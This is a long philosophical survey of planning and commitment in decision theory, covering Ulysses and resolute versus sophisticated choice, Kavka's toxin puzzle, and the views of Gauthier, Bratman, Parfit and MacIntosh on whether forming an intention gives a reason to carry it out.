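Hammond proved that, among sophisticated planners, only those who obey expected utility theory can plan on following whichever path they judge best at the start. He took this as a reason to obey the theory, whereas McClennen took it as a reason to reject sophisticated choice. They disagree about whether an earlier plan can matter at a later choice. Hammond treats each later choice as the first choice in a new and smaller decision tree, and settles what the agent does there without reference to what she had planned, so a resolution could never make a difference.

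The main objection to McClennen is that the comparison assumes the later self will comply. The resolute planner gets 10 in the table on the assumption that he holds his course. The naive planner has the same plan and would also get 10 if he held his course. They differ in what they do at the island. Ulysses in port has good reason to doubt that he will hold his course, since no sailor before him has had the willpower to leave, so it doesn't help him to know that he would do well if he complied.

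The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what it would mean to choose against one's own preferences in order to keep a plan. If Ulysses cares about keeping his commitments, the value of the outcomes should reflect this, and if he cares enough, he will prefer to hold his course when he reaches the island. A sophisticated planner would predict that and also sail without being tied up. If he prefers to turn, all things considered, it is hard to see why he would hold his course. Defenders of resolute choice might answer that he won't be free to turn, but then his resolution restrains him just as a rope would.

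This is less convincing if a preference is only a view about which outcome looks better apart from the plan. A dieter can find the cake more attractive than the fruit and still take the fruit because she decided to that morning. That description is coherent, and people do behave this way, but it doesn't follow that she is rational to do so, as McClennen needs to show. According to the encyclopedia, his theory departs from sophisticated choice only under conditions that Ulysses, whose attitudes change, does not meet. If so, McClennen's theory doesn't show that Ulysses would be rational to keep his resolution, even though keeping it would get him the 10 in the last row of the table.

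### When is an unbound plan feasible?

van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, propose a formal limit on what an agent can intend. She must have a plan that guarantees the outcome she intends. Someone can intend to buy a lottery ticket, for example, but not to win the lottery. In one of their examples, an agent will get 200 if a coin lands tails and 100 if it lands heads. She can intend to make the moves that would get her 200 if it lands tails, but she cannot intend to get 200.

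By this test, Ulysses can intend to sail free and get home, because both moves are his own and together they guarantee the payoff of 10. A sophisticated planner in effect treats the second move like the coin, as an event with some probability. Van Hees and Roy don't have to choose between these views, because their agents never change how they value the outcomes and always choose what they value most.

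The naive planner is wrong to count every path as feasible, but it would also be wrong to ignore how adopting a plan can affect what the agent later does. The stricter of Holly Smith's two senses of ability suggests a better test, on which an unbound plan is feasible if adopting it now would lead the agent to carry it out. Whether it would is a question of fact, and the agent's own record is evidence. If Ulysses has kept 95 in 100 of his resolutions in similar situations, sailing free with a resolution is worth 9.5 and he should leave the rope behind. If he has kept only 60 in 100, he should take the rope.

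A sophisticated planner can accept all of this, since he only needs to know what he will do, not whether it will be rational. He and McClennen can therefore recommend the same voyage and still disagree about whether the man who holds his course at the island is rational. McClennen could say that he is, while an orthodox decision theorist would say that the man acted irrationally if he still preferred to turn, and that his earlier self was lucky.

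### When preferences change and when only the incentives change

The song changes what Ulysses wants, but in Newcomb-style cases the agent can want the same things throughout. Suppose Hume's first farmer gains 6 from his neighbour's help and loses 2 by helping in return. He values getting help without returning it at 6, mutual help at 4 and no help at 0. He ranks these outcomes the same way before and after the harvest. The only change is that after the harvest he already has the gain, and only the loss from helping in return is left.

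Ulysses and the farmer have different preferences from the start. In port, Ulysses most wants to keep to his plan. The farmer most wants to get his neighbour's help and then defect, and he wants to be someone who keeps the plan only because his neighbour would not help him otherwise. Newcomb's agent is like the farmer, since she ranks $1,001,000 first both before and after the prediction.

Ulysses has some good reasons to guard against his later self that don't apply to the farmer. Spohn proposes that an agent should judge whether each of her possible future selves would have a better or worse point of view than she has now, or one she cannot compare with her own. She should seek the better ones, for instance by getting information, and protect herself against the worse ones, such as a self that has forgotten things or been brainwashed. Ulysses in port can reasonably expect to be worse placed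 to decide once he is under the spell. The farmer after the harvest has forgotten nothing and acquired no strange desires, so he has no such reason to distrust himself.

The philosopher Michael Bratman holds that a rational planner will usually avoid changing her plans in ways she will later regret. On this view, someone saving for retirement should not spend this month's contribution, because she will be sorry when she is old. But a farmer who is moving to Florida and doesn't care about his neighbour will not regret staying at home.

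McClennen and Gauthier's argument extends to the farmer, because it depends only on how well each kind of planner does. If his neighbour can tell what kind of planner he is, a resolute farmer gets 4 and a sophisticated one who cannot bind himself gets 0. But being resolute is harder for the farmer than for Ulysses. In port, Ulysses has an obvious reason to intend to hold his course, because holding it will get him home. The farmer gains nothing by returning the help, so his only reason to intend to return it is that the intention will get him help first.

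## Can an agent intend to do what it expects to have no reason to do?

Some people will feel that Hume's farmer owes his neighbour something for her help, but the agent in Kavka's (1983) *The Toxin Puzzle* owes nobody anything. A billionaire offers her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. At midnight a brain scanner, whose accuracy she does not doubt, will check whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning, hours before she is due to drink the toxin. She doesn't have to drink it to keep the money, and she is free to change her mind once she has been paid.

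She would gladly be ill for a day in return for a million dollars. If the billionaire were paying her to drink the toxin, she would drink it.

### Ways of trying to win the money

The agent first thinks that she can skip the toxin and keep the money. But if she still thinks so at midnight, she will not intend to drink it. She then considers actually drinking it, which would be well worth doing for a million dollars, but she sees that this can't be necessary, because by the afternoon the money will either be in her account or not, whether or not she drinks.

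So she decides to intend tonight to drink the toxin, and to change her mind after midnight. The contract allows her to change her mind, but this plan fails because if she is already planning to do so, she is planning not to drink tomorrow afternoon. At most, Kavka writes, she intends to intend to drink it.

The scheme is even less likely to work here than in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor might miss the planned switch. An agent who plans to switch would not have the intention that the billionaire is paying for, even if no machine could detect the plan.

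Her son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests that she bind herself. She could promise someone who would never release her that she will drink the toxin, arrange for all her assets to go to the political party she likes least if she doesn't drink, or hire a hitman to kill her if she doesn't. Any of these would give her a strong reason to drink tomorrow. But her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract rules out external incentives, hypnosis and forgetting the relevant facts. A promise to herself would help only if she took pride in never releasing herself from such promises, and she doesn't.

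With Newcomb's problem in mind, she looks for evidence that drinking and winning go together. If all the earlier recipients who drank had won and all the others had lost, she might persuade herself that she had to drink. Her nephew, a private investigator, reports that she is the first to receive the offer, though Kavka also gives an alternative in which past winners drank less often than past losers. As midnight approaches, she grits her teeth and mutters repeatedly that she will drink the toxin.

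### Kavka's argument

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the reasoning in numbered steps, which come to this:

1. Nothing the agent does tomorrow afternoon will affect whether she has won the money.
2. So she will have no good reason to drink the toxin.
3. She will have a substantial reason not to drink it, namely the pain.
4. She knows all this tonight.
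5. She cannot intend to do something if she rightly believes that she will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
6. So she cannot form the intention tonight.
7. So she cannot win the money.

Kavka supports the fifth step, which is the contentious one, with an account of what intentions are. He thinks they are dispositions to act, based on features of the act or its possible consequences that the agent values. A disposition here is a readiness to do one particular thing, not a standing tendency. If intentions were inner performances or orders to oneself, the agent would only have to produce one at midnight. On Kavka's account, the million gives her no basis for an intention to drink, because it is a consequence of the intention and not of the drinking.

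Kavka's other moral is that intentions, like beliefs, are only partly under voluntary control. Someone who would benefit from believing that it is raining can't make herself believe it while looking at a dry street, because her evidence limits what she can believe. In the same way, her reasons for acting limit what she can intend. The intention to drink is excellent when judged by its effects but foolish when judged by the act intended. Kavka thinks that an agent facing this conflict can't be rational in every respect, and that she may have to lose her correct belief that she doesn't need to drink.

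According to Levy, there are only three ways to show that the agent can form the intention after all. One could show this directly, show that she can drink the toxin, or show that drinking it would be rational. The last two need an extra premise linking drinking the toxin to intending to drink it.

She can drink the toxin by Gauthier's test of what a person can do, because the vial is within reach and she would drink it for a second million. The extra premise, that she can intend to do whatever she can do, is harder to defend. Most people could throw their house keys into a river on the way to work, but it is hard to see how someone could intend this at breakfast while sure that she would have no reason to do it.

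Levy calls the attempt to show that drinking would be rational the "Rationalist Solution" and considers it arguably the most popular approach among philosophers. Gauthier and McClennen both defend versions of it. It depends on whether an intention that was worth forming can make the act itself rational. If it can, step 2 is false. Levy warns that although the intention is plainly worth having, inferring from this that the agent can form it would assume what Kavka denies.

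### A man who would drink the toxin anyway

Mele (1992), in *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, approaches the question directly by looking for someone who intends to drink the toxin even though he knows he will have no reason to drink it. Mele requires the winner to be convinced at midnight that he will have no reason to drink. This excludes people with a heroic commitment to honouring their intentions, because the commitment would give them a reason.

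Mele's first candidate, Fred, slips the toxin into his favourite afternoon drink and arranges to forget about it. At midnight, before he forgets, he intends to drink the toxin unknowingly the next day. Fred wins nothing, because he breaks the rule against forgetting. But Mele thinks Fred still intends to drink the toxin without having any reason to drink it, which would refute Kavka's general claim about intentions. One might reply that Fred intends only to drink tea, which he expects to contain the toxin. Mele concedes that the case does not refute a weaker claim, which covers only intentions to do something intentionally.

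His second candidate, Ted, is meant to refute the weaker claim too. An evil genius makes sure that Ted drinks any non-lethal toxin that comes near him, by mistake or in his sleep if necessary. Ted controls only whether he drinks it intentionally, and he doesn't care either way. He also never loses an intention unless he deliberately abandons it, which he would do only for a reason.

When the billionaire makes his offer, Ted reasons that he will be ill in any case, so he might as well be paid for it. Tomorrow he will have no reason to drink the toxin, but he will also have no reason to abandon his intention to drink it, since he would then drink it unintentionally. He can therefore expect to carry out the intention, and Mele sees nothing to stop him from forming it. The prize settles the matter for Ted as a coin toss sometimes does for people with two equally good options, even though the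 result of the toss is not a reason in favour of the option it selects.

Ted has no more reason to drink the toxin than anyone else, but he is confident that he will. Mele concludes that an ordinary agent fails to form the intention to drink because she is convinced that she won't even try. If so, Kavka is partly right. The ordinary agent is convinced of this because she knows that she will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Her lack of reasons therefore explains her failure to form the intention, but only because it leads her to expect that she won't try to drink.

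Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*, uses the case of Laura to answer the objection that Ted only predicts that he will drink. Laura has Tourette syndrome and can tell, during a dull philosophy talk, that she will start cursing within a minute. She decides to curse at once, on purpose. Her case shows that someone can intend an act she thinks she will perform anyway. But she curses for a reason, such as gaining a sense of control or making the talk stop, so her case doesn't show that anyone can intend an act for which they have no reason.

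Rudy-Hiller agrees with Mele that Ted can win, but disagrees about why. He distinguishes reasons that would justify an act from motives that would explain it. People often intend, out of weakness or spite, to do things they know they can't justify, so a lack of justification doesn't make an intention impossible. On his account, an agent cannot intend an act if she believes she will have no motive that could explain her doing it intentionally. Ted's motive is that he has formed the intention and has no reason to revoke it.

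Rudy-Hiller admits that this is a strange motive. He also thinks that his principle explains Mele's, since an ordinary agent is sure she won't try to drink because she can foresee no motive for trying. He may be right, but this makes little difference to who can win the million, because someone who can foresee no motive for drinking will normally also expect not to try.

### Is the million a reason to intend?

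Another explanation is that the million is not a real reason to intend to drink. *Intentions, action, and reasons. A new look at the Toxin Puzzle* (Semerani, 2025) includes this among the rival replies. On this view, only reasons for an act can be reasons to intend it. The million would instead be a reason to cause oneself to have the intention. Levy attributes this conclusion about the toxin case to Michael Bratman.

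Hiring a hypnotist and signing the son's contract are ordinary acts, and a million dollars is an excellent reason to do either, but the billionaire has banned both. The agent can only make up her mind to drink, and if Bratman is right, she has no reason to do that. Similarly, a prize for believing in ghosts is a reason to visit a hypnotist, but it is not evidence that ghosts exist.

Morauta (2010), in *In Defence of State-Based Reasons to Intend*, argues that the benefits of having an intention can be reasons to have it. On his reconstruction, the opposing argument has two premises. The first is that a reason to intend something must be one for which someone could intend it. The second is that people can intend an act only for reasons that are also reasons to do it. He has some doubts about the first premise but mainly attacks the second, using two examples.

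In one case, a billionaire offers Morauta a million dollars if, thirty seconds from now, he intends to raise his arm thirty seconds after that. She will pay before the time comes to raise it, and she can't take the money back. Morauta is fairly sure he could form this intention for the money, perhaps with a little training, and quite sure that somebody could.

In the other, Claire can't decide whether to see a film tonight or have dinner with friends. The options are evenly balanced, and her dithering is keeping her from her work. She decides on the film, partly because deciding will let her put the matter out of her mind. That benefit is no reason to see the film, but it seems to be one of her reasons for intending to see it. In *Commanding Intentions and Prize-Winning Decisions*, Clarke likewise argues that ordinary agents can have good reasons for a decision that are not reasons for doing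 what they decide to do.

Claire's case is realistic, but she would have gained the same peace of mind by deciding on dinner. A sceptic can therefore say that she had a reason to decide, but no extra reason to decide on the film. The arm-raising case avoids this reply, because the billionaire pays for only one of the two possible intentions. But it depends on Morauta's confidence about what people could bring themselves to intend.

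In both examples, the agent has little reason not to do the act when the time comes. Claire would enjoy the film as much as the dinner, and raising an arm has no downside. Morauta advises against starting with the toxin example because its special features complicate matters.

Suppose that raising the arm also caused a pinprick in one version of the case, an electric shock in the next, and a day of illness in the last. The million is on offer in every version, so if it is a reason to intend in the first, it should be one in the last. But the intention would become harder to form as the harm grew, presumably because the agent would be less inclined to expect that she would raise her arm. So even if Morauta is right that the million is a reason to intend, it doesn't follow that the agent can form the intention.

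### Intending while doubting that one will act

Philosophers disagree about what an agent must believe to intend to do something. Some hold that she must believe she will do it, and others only that she must not believe she won't. Mele's diagnosis of the toxin case is weaker still, since it rules out the intention only if she is convinced that she won't even try.

Rudy-Hiller notes that Elizabeth Anscombe suggested a person can intend to do something while fully believing that she won't do it. For example, a prisoner might intend to stay silent even though he is certain that he will talk under torture. His case doesn't show that the toxin agent can intend to drink, because he expects to try to stay silent, whereas she expects to leave the vial on the table and only her own decision will stop her from drinking.

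Rudy-Hiller reports that Clarke treats Mele's condition as a rule of rationality only. On that view, it may be possible, though irrational, to intend what one is sure one won't even try to do. The agent could then still win the prize, because the scanner tests only whether she has the intention. But it is hard to see what that intention would consist of. Someone who intends to be ill tomorrow afternoon will cancel her dinner tomorrow night. Someone who is convinced that she won't try to drink will keep the dinner date and make no other preparations, whatever she tells herself at midnight. If she has no tendency to act or plan as though she will drink, she seems to lack the intention rather than to have an irrational one.

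This argument does not apply to someone who is unsure whether she will drink. Morauta doubts that everyone in the puzzle would expect not to drink, since some people are unreflective or irrational, and some believe that they always do what they intend. Suppose a woman thinks that if she formed the intention, there would be a 40% chance of her drinking the toxin, because she has sometimes kept resolutions after they had lost their point. Under the strictest rule she can't intend to drink, because she doesn't believe that she will. Nor can she under a rule Mele mentions, against intending what one will "probably" not do. But his final diagnosis doesn't rule out her intending to drink, because she isn't convinced that she won't try. That seems right, since people sincerely intend to give up smoking even when they think they will probably fail.

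The agent's intention might still be irrational. Morauta describes Emily, who intends to drink the toxin to win the prize but believes she ought not to drink it. She would still be paid, but Morauta thinks she is irrational because she intends to do what she believes she ought not to do. He sees nothing irrational in her having formed the intention for the money.

The woman's uncertainty also has to last until midnight. If she is unsure only because she hasn't thought about tomorrow afternoon, working through Kavka's first three steps may convince her that she won't drink. Those steps may not remove her doubt if it comes from having kept pointless resolutions before. Either way, she can't make herself unsure to get the money, because that would mean choosing what to believe.

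### What the intention would be worth

Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, calculates the value of the intention when the billionaire uses a fallible lie detector. The agent states whether she intends to drink, and the machine classifies her statement as true or false. Let M be the prize and T the monetary cost of the illness. If the machine classifies a true statement as true with probability a, an agent who intends to drink and says so has an expected payoff of aM − T. If it detects a lie with probability c, an agent who falsely claims this intention has an expected payoff of (1 − c)M.

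Wapner sets M at $1,000,000, T at $100,000, a at 0.9 and c at 0.8. The honest intender can expect $800,000 and the liar $200,000. Someone who admits that she doesn't intend to drink can expect $100,000, because the machine wrongly classifies one true statement in ten as a lie. The best option is to form the intention, but Wapner thinks that a rational person can't do this, so she should lie and hope that the machine doesn't detect it.

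If the machine recognizes truths and lies with the same probability p, intending honestly beats lying when p exceeds 0.5 + T/2M. With these figures the threshold is 0.55. If the illness cost only $1,000, it would be 0.5005, the same as in Newcomb's problem. Since a machine only needs to be slightly better than chance, Wapner suggests that researchers could try the offer on real people, but he knows of no study that has done so.

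His formula subtracts all of T from the honest intender's payoff, even when the machine makes a mistake and she gets no money. It therefore assumes that anyone who intends to drink will drink. If she would drink only with probability f, her expected payoff is aM − fT, which is $860,000 at f = 0.4 and $890,000 at f = 0.1. The less likely she is to drink, the more the intention is worth to her, as long as she can still form it. On Mele's account, she can't form it if she is convinced that she won't even try to drink.

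## Does forming an intention give a reason to carry it out?

An agent who has formed an intention because having it is rewarded must still decide whether to act on it. By then she has either received the reward or not, and acting can only leave her worse off. Hume's farmers are a better first example than the toxin puzzle, because returning a neighbour's help is ordinary.

In Gauthier's version, the neighbour has to help first, and the farmer will leave for Florida once the harvests are in. The neighbour is a good judge of sincerity and the farmer is a poor liar, so she will help only if his assurance is sincere. Gauthier avoids the word "promise" because he wants to know what is rational without relying on a moral duty to keep one's word. In the figures used earlier, the farmer values getting help without returning it at 6, mutual help at 4 and no help at 0.

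Four claims about him seem plausible one at a time:

- He would do better by giving a sincere assurance and keeping it than by giving none.
- He can give the assurance sincerely only if he expects to have sufficient reason to keep it.
- His reasons for an act come only from how well his life will go from then on if he does it.
- He wants the same things after the harvest as before it.

Together, these claims imply that he harvests alone and gets 0 when he could have had 4. Gauthier avoids this conclusion by denying that only later consequences count.

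### Which commitments to keep

Gauthier assumes that the farmer's aim is for his life to go as well as possible. A way of deliberating can serve that aim both through the acts it leads him to choose and through the acts it makes possible. He can't give sincere assurances if he judges every act by its own consequences, but he can if he is prepared to keep the assurances that benefit him. Gauthier concludes that the second way of deliberating is the rational one. On this view, an act is rational if rational deliberation selects it, even when the agent knows that another act would have better results from that moment on.

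Gauthier thinks the farmer cannot both treat the assurance as decisive when he gives it and treat the consequences as decisive a week later. To give the assurance sincerely, the farmer must expect it to outweigh the consequences when he acts, and he can't expect this if he knows he will weigh them the other way.

Gauthier's proposed rule depends on a notion he calls intentional compatibility. An act is intentionally compatible with an agent's earlier acts if she could have done each of them intentionally while consciously intending this later act. A man could buy a plane ticket to Boston while intending to stay at home, though he probably wouldn't, so staying at home is compatible with having bought the ticket. The farmer, however, could not have sincerely assured his neighbour of his help while intending to stay at home.

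Requiring compatibility in every case would be too strict. Suppose a woman promises to meet a friend tomorrow, come what may, forgetting that she needs the day to prepare for an important interview. Missing the meeting would only slightly inconvenience the friend. Gauthier thinks she should break the promise.

Gauthier also rejects a rule that requires compatibility only with earlier acts that were themselves rational. A buyer might offer $100 for something that he should have realised the owner would sell for $50. His offer was not rational, so this rule would let him take the object and refuse to pay. But a seller who knew he reasoned this way would not hand it over, and the buyer would lose a purchase worth making even at $100.

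Gauthier's own test goes like this:

1. The agent checks whether any act now open to her is incompatible with something she did earlier. If none is, she chooses by consequences in the ordinary way.
2. If one is, she works out how well her life will go if she takes the best of the compatible acts.
3. She works out how well it would have gone if she had made no such commitment.
4. If keeping the commitment does at least as well, she takes the best compatible act. If it does worse, the commitment was foolish, and she takes the best of all the acts now open to her.

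The farmer compares 4 with 0 and goes to help. If the object is worth $120 to the buyer, he compares a gain of $20 with nothing, and pays. The woman with the interview compares a damaged career with an undamaged one, and stays at home. Someone may still have to honour a foolish commitment for other reasons, for instance because breaking it would ruin her reputation.

Gauthier leaves the 6 that the farmer could get by defecting out of this comparison. He argues that the farmer cannot sincerely give an assurance while choosing to break it. He also thinks that the farmer cannot give the assurance if he means to reconsider later and stay at home if that looks best, because that would amount to a conditional intention to defect. The farmer therefore keeps the power to defect but must not deliberate about whether to use it unless his commitment proves foolish.

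For Gauthier, forming an intention is not enough to create a reason to carry it out. If it were, anyone could create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. Someone who decides on a whim to walk to the next village in the rain, and gains nothing from having decided, can drop the idea when she reaches the door. She has a special reason to carry out an intention only if having it and carrying it out would leave her better off than never having had it.

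### An unlucky bargain

Gauthier's test compares how things have turned out with how they would have been otherwise, which is a problem when a sensible assurance turns out badly. In his example, chance decides how burdensome it will be for a farmer to return his neighbour's help, and the farmer learns the result only after the neighbour has helped him.

| What happens | Value to the farmer | Value to his neighbour |
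|---|---|---|
| Neither helps | 5 | 9 |
| She helps, he is lucky (probability 0.8) and returns the help | 8 | 10 |
| She helps, he is unlucky (probability 0.2) and returns the help | 0 | 10 |
| She helps and he does not return it | 10 | 0 |

If he gives an assurance and always keeps it, his expected value is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.4, more than the 5 he gets without a deal. But if he is unlucky, keeping the assurance leaves him with 0, when he would have had 5 if he had never given it, so by Gauthier's test he should then break it.

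He knows this beforehand, so he can sincerely say only that he will help if he is lucky. That isn't enough for his neighbour, because her expected value from helping would be 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, and she can have 9 by keeping to her own field. She would accept an unconditional assurance, which is worth 10 to her, but he can't give one.

He gains by giving an unconditional assurance if his chance of being lucky is above 0.625, since 8 × 0.625 = 5. A conditional assurance is enough for her if that chance is above 0.9. Between 0.625 and 0.9, both would gain from an unconditional assurance, but Gauthier's farmer cannot sincerely give one.

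Gauthier once held a view that avoids this result. On that view, the farmer would keep his assurance simply because giving it was rational given what he knew at the time. Gauthier gave this view up because the unlucky farmer has since learned that the commitment has made his life go worse, and keeping the assurance anyway would ignore that knowledge.

This seems a weak reason to release the farmer. He always knew he had a one-in-five chance of being unlucky, so the bad result doesn't show that he reasoned badly. Someone who loses a fair bet also learns that she would have done better not to bet, but hardly anyone thinks this gives her a reason not to pay. Gauthier could reply that the loser has a moral debt, and that he has set moral debts aside here. But that reply doesn't make it any clearer why the farmer's luck should matter, since his good reasons for committing himself didn't depend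 on it.

Gauthier's own remedy is to let the agent adopt a policy, which he treats as a commitment covering many cases. Suppose the farmer makes ten such bargains with different neighbours and is lucky in eight. The ten are worth 64 to him, against 50 if he had made none, so he can keep an unlucky assurance and still be better off than without the policy. This doesn't help a farmer who will make only one bargain before leaving for Florida, or one who has a bad run. If he was lucky in only six of the first nine bargains, they have brought him 48, and keeping an unlucky tenth would leave him below 50. A neighbour who knew his record would foresee this and refuse to help.

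Gauthier eventually concedes that no account of reasons can guarantee that an agent who follows it will do best as judged from every point in time. Before the draw, the farmer does best by being ready to keep the assurance even if the draw is unlucky, but after an unlucky draw the farmer does best by not keeping it.

### Is it rational to drink the toxin?

In the toxin case, where a billionaire pays for the intention to drink and not for drinking, there is no such uncertainty, and Gauthier applies his test directly. The agent who drinks has a million dollars and a day of illness, and she prefers this to having neither, which is how she would have ended up without the intention. Not drinking would be incompatible with her sincere intention, so the rational thing to do is to drink. On this view, Kavka's premise that she will have no good reason to drink is false, and she can form the intention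 because she knows this.

Gauthier supports this verdict with a comparison. Suppose that just before midnight she could have herself strapped to a couch, with a tube that would release the toxin into her mouth in the morning, and that the donor would accept this as proof of her intention. She would surely agree to a wretched night on the couch for a million dollars. If so, Gauthier argues, it must also be rational to make up her mind to drink, since that earns her the same money without the wretched night.

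That is a good argument for making up her mind to drink if she can, but not yet for drinking in the morning. The woman on the couch has no choice in the morning, so nobody has to show that she has a reason to drink, but the other woman is free and has to find one. Gilbert Harman makes this distinction in a 1998 chapter on Kavka's puzzle, where he says that the prize gives her reasons to intend to drink but leaves open whether she will have any reason to drink.

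Gauthier anticipates the objection. He says that anyone who thinks it rational to decide to drink the toxin, but not to drink it, has made rationality an obstacle that a rational agent must outwit. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin". Whether that supports drinking depends on whether an act is sensible whenever it is sensible to be the sort of person who would do it.

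Crossley (1996), in *Toxic dispositions in strategic rational choice*, sides with Gauthier and argues that an act done to further a plan is rational if the plan as a whole is the best one for the agent. This is plausible when the act contributes to the plan's purpose, as when a student puts up with an evening's revision because it helps her get a degree. But in the toxin puzzle, the money is in the agent's account before she picks up the vial, so drinking completes the plan without furthering its purpose.

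### How the agent will feel about it afterwards

Michael Bratman disagrees with Gauthier about the toxin, although he too thinks intentions should be somewhat stable. Bratman (2009), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, starts from the fact that people settle on partial plans in advance, fill them in over time, and use them to coordinate their own actions and to coordinate with others. They could not do this if they reopened every decision whenever another option looked better.

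It is hard to say which decisions should stay closed. According to Alberts, in *Bratman on Intending*, Bratman thinks resolute planning leaves too little room for a change of mind and sophisticated planning leaves too much. He therefore adds a condition about regret. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give it in two parts: at the end of the plan, the agent would be glad of sticking to her resolution if she had stuck to it, and would regret abandoning it if she had abandoned it.

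Someone tempted to spend this month's retirement savings, as in the earlier example, meets both parts of the condition, so she should keep to her plan. The agent with the vial does not, so by this standard her intention gives her no reason to drink. If she leaves the vial alone, she will be healthy and rich at the end of the plan, with nothing to regret. If she drinks, she may be glad she formed the intention, but she has no cause to be glad she carried it out.

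Gauthier and Bratman both let the agent look beyond the moment of action, but Gauthier compares keeping the commitment with never having made it, while Bratman compares keeping it with abandoning it. On Gauthier's comparison, drinking is better by a million dollars less a day's illness. On Bratman's, the agent has the million either way, so he won't regret not drinking. The departing farmer won't regret staying at home either, so Bratman's condition gives him no reason to return the help. If he knows this, he can't sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return it.

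Some philosophers think regret is too broad to explain what sustains a commitment. *What on Earth Was I Thinking* (Hinchman 2017) says that Bratman first argued from the practical need for stable intentions and later from an account of when an attitude speaks for the agent. Hinchman makes self-trust central instead. An agent should want to avoid looking back and wondering how she could have trusted her intention. An earlier article, *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010), describes this as a third perspective, from which the agent looks back on how her intending self and her acting self were related. This probably makes no difference to the toxin case, since an agent who drank a pointless dose of poison because she had once intended to would have good reason to wonder how she could have trusted that intention.

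John Broome demands still less of an agent over time. He holds that it is irrational for an intention to disappear just because the agent forgets it, but he defends no stronger requirement that it should last. The woman with the vial doesn't violate this requirement, because she remembers her intention, sees no point in it and revokes it. One objection is that the requirement is too weak for choices between options the agent can't rank, such as two very different careers. If someone settles on one by an act of will and then keeps switching without any new reason, something seems to have gone wrong, although she has forgotten nothing. A stronger requirement might rule out this switching without ruling out the change of mind in the toxin case, since the woman with the vial has a reason to revoke her intention.

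### A useful disposition and an irrational act

Derek Parfit accepts much of what Gauthier says about the value of being trustworthy. If others can tell what we intend to do, it may well be in our interests to be disposed to keep our word, and it may be rational to acquire that disposition. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) denies only that it must then be rational to act on the disposition.

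Parfit's main example, which he takes from the economist Thomas Schelling, involves a robber who threatens to kill a man's children one by one until the man opens his safe. The man swallows a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber sees him take it, knows that threats no longer work on him and prepares to leave. Before the robber has gone, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was an excellent idea, but burning the manuscripts did no good, since the robber was already convinced. Parfit thinks it absurd to call that act rational merely because it came from a state that was useful to be in.

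Parfit was criticizing an earlier version of Gauthier's theory, in which an act is rational if it results from a disposition that benefits the agent. Gauthier's 1994 theory is harder to attack in this way. It counts an act as rational only if the agent selects it through rational deliberation, and a man who burns his manuscripts in order to save them is not deliberating as Gauthier recommends.

Another of Parfit's objections does apply here. He asks why we should act on a disposition now just because its past benefits may have been greater than its present costs. Suppose that the neighbour's help saved the farmer's life last year, and that returning it now would kill him. He has gained a year of life, so he is better off than if he had given no assurance, and by Gauthier's test he should help her. Parfit admits that this sort of loyalty has some appeal in the case of promises. But the appeal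 probably comes from gratitude or duty, and Gauthier's farmer is supposed to be acting on neither.

Gauthier complains that the orthodox view makes rationality an obstacle to living well. Parfit doesn't regard this as an objection, because circumstances can reward bad reasoning of any kind. If a demon paid people to believe that an act is rational only when the person doing it is named Bertie and wears a pink bow tie, the belief would be profitable but false. Shelly Kagan raised a related difficulty for an early version of Gauthier's argument, which began from the standard view that one should always do what is best for oneself and concluded that one should adopt Gauthier's view instead. The two views are incompatible, so if the standard view is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard view is false, it doesn't matter what it recommends believing.

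Gauthier's 1994 view offers an answer to the demon, though not everyone will accept it. A belief aims at truth, and whether it is true does not depend on how anyone reasons. Gauthier denies that acts have a similarly independent standard. He thinks which acts are rational depends on which way of deliberating best serves the agent's aim. Parfit thinks there is an independent fact about which acts are rational, and that the woman with the vial can see it when she asks what drinking would achieve. Examples won't easily settle this central disagreement, because each of them can describe every example in his own terms.

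Parfit's view leaves the farmer with a practical problem, because he would like to be trustworthy but believes it would be irrational to return the help. Gauthier says the farmer cannot sincerely assure his neighbour that he will return it while believing this. Parfit thinks some people could become disposed to do what they consider irrational, since drugs and hypnosis can bring this about. He grants that such methods may have drawbacks, but notes that Gauthier's alternative may be no easier, because people can't readily adopt a view about what is rational just because holding it would benefit them. If the farmer has no such method, he harvests alone, and Parfit can say only what Lewis says of the two-boxer, that the rewards went to a different sort of person.

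### Changing what one wants

The philosopher Duncan MacIntosh thinks that Gauthier's theory fails on its own terms. The farmer becomes someone who keeps his assurances because that will get him help. MacIntosh (1991) argues in *Preference's Progress* that once the help has come, the same reasoning favours becoming a defector, since the cooperative disposition can now only leave the farmer worse off. If a rational agent acts on whichever disposition it now benefits him to have, the farmer will switch and stay at home. The neighbour can foresee this, so she won't come.

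Gauthier might answer that a farmer who was going to switch never had the useful disposition. MacIntosh then asks what stops a farmer who does have it from switching. If nothing does, he is free to switch and has the same reason to do so as before. If the disposition is irrevocable, it causes him to help without giving him a reason to, much as the ropes held Ulysses to the mast.

MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, extends this objection to Gauthier's 1994 test. Gauthier can resist it more easily there, because the test does not require the farmer to have whichever intention is most beneficial now, and a new intention to stay at home would itself be incompatible with the assurance. But MacIntosh can direct the same objection at the constraint itself. The farmer accepted it only because it served his aims, and it no longer does, though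 his aims have not changed. It is hard to see what reason Gauthier can then give the farmer to comply, except that he would have been worse off without the constraint.

MacIntosh's solution is for the farmer to change his preferences before he gives the assurance, so that he cares about keeping it. Suppose he comes to value keeping his word in such cases at 3. Mutual help is then worth 7 to him, while getting help without returning it is still worth 6. He will go to his neighbour's field because he prefers to, she can see that he will, and he can assure her sincerely. Judged by his old preferences, he gets 4 instead of 0, so those preferences gave him a reason to make the change.

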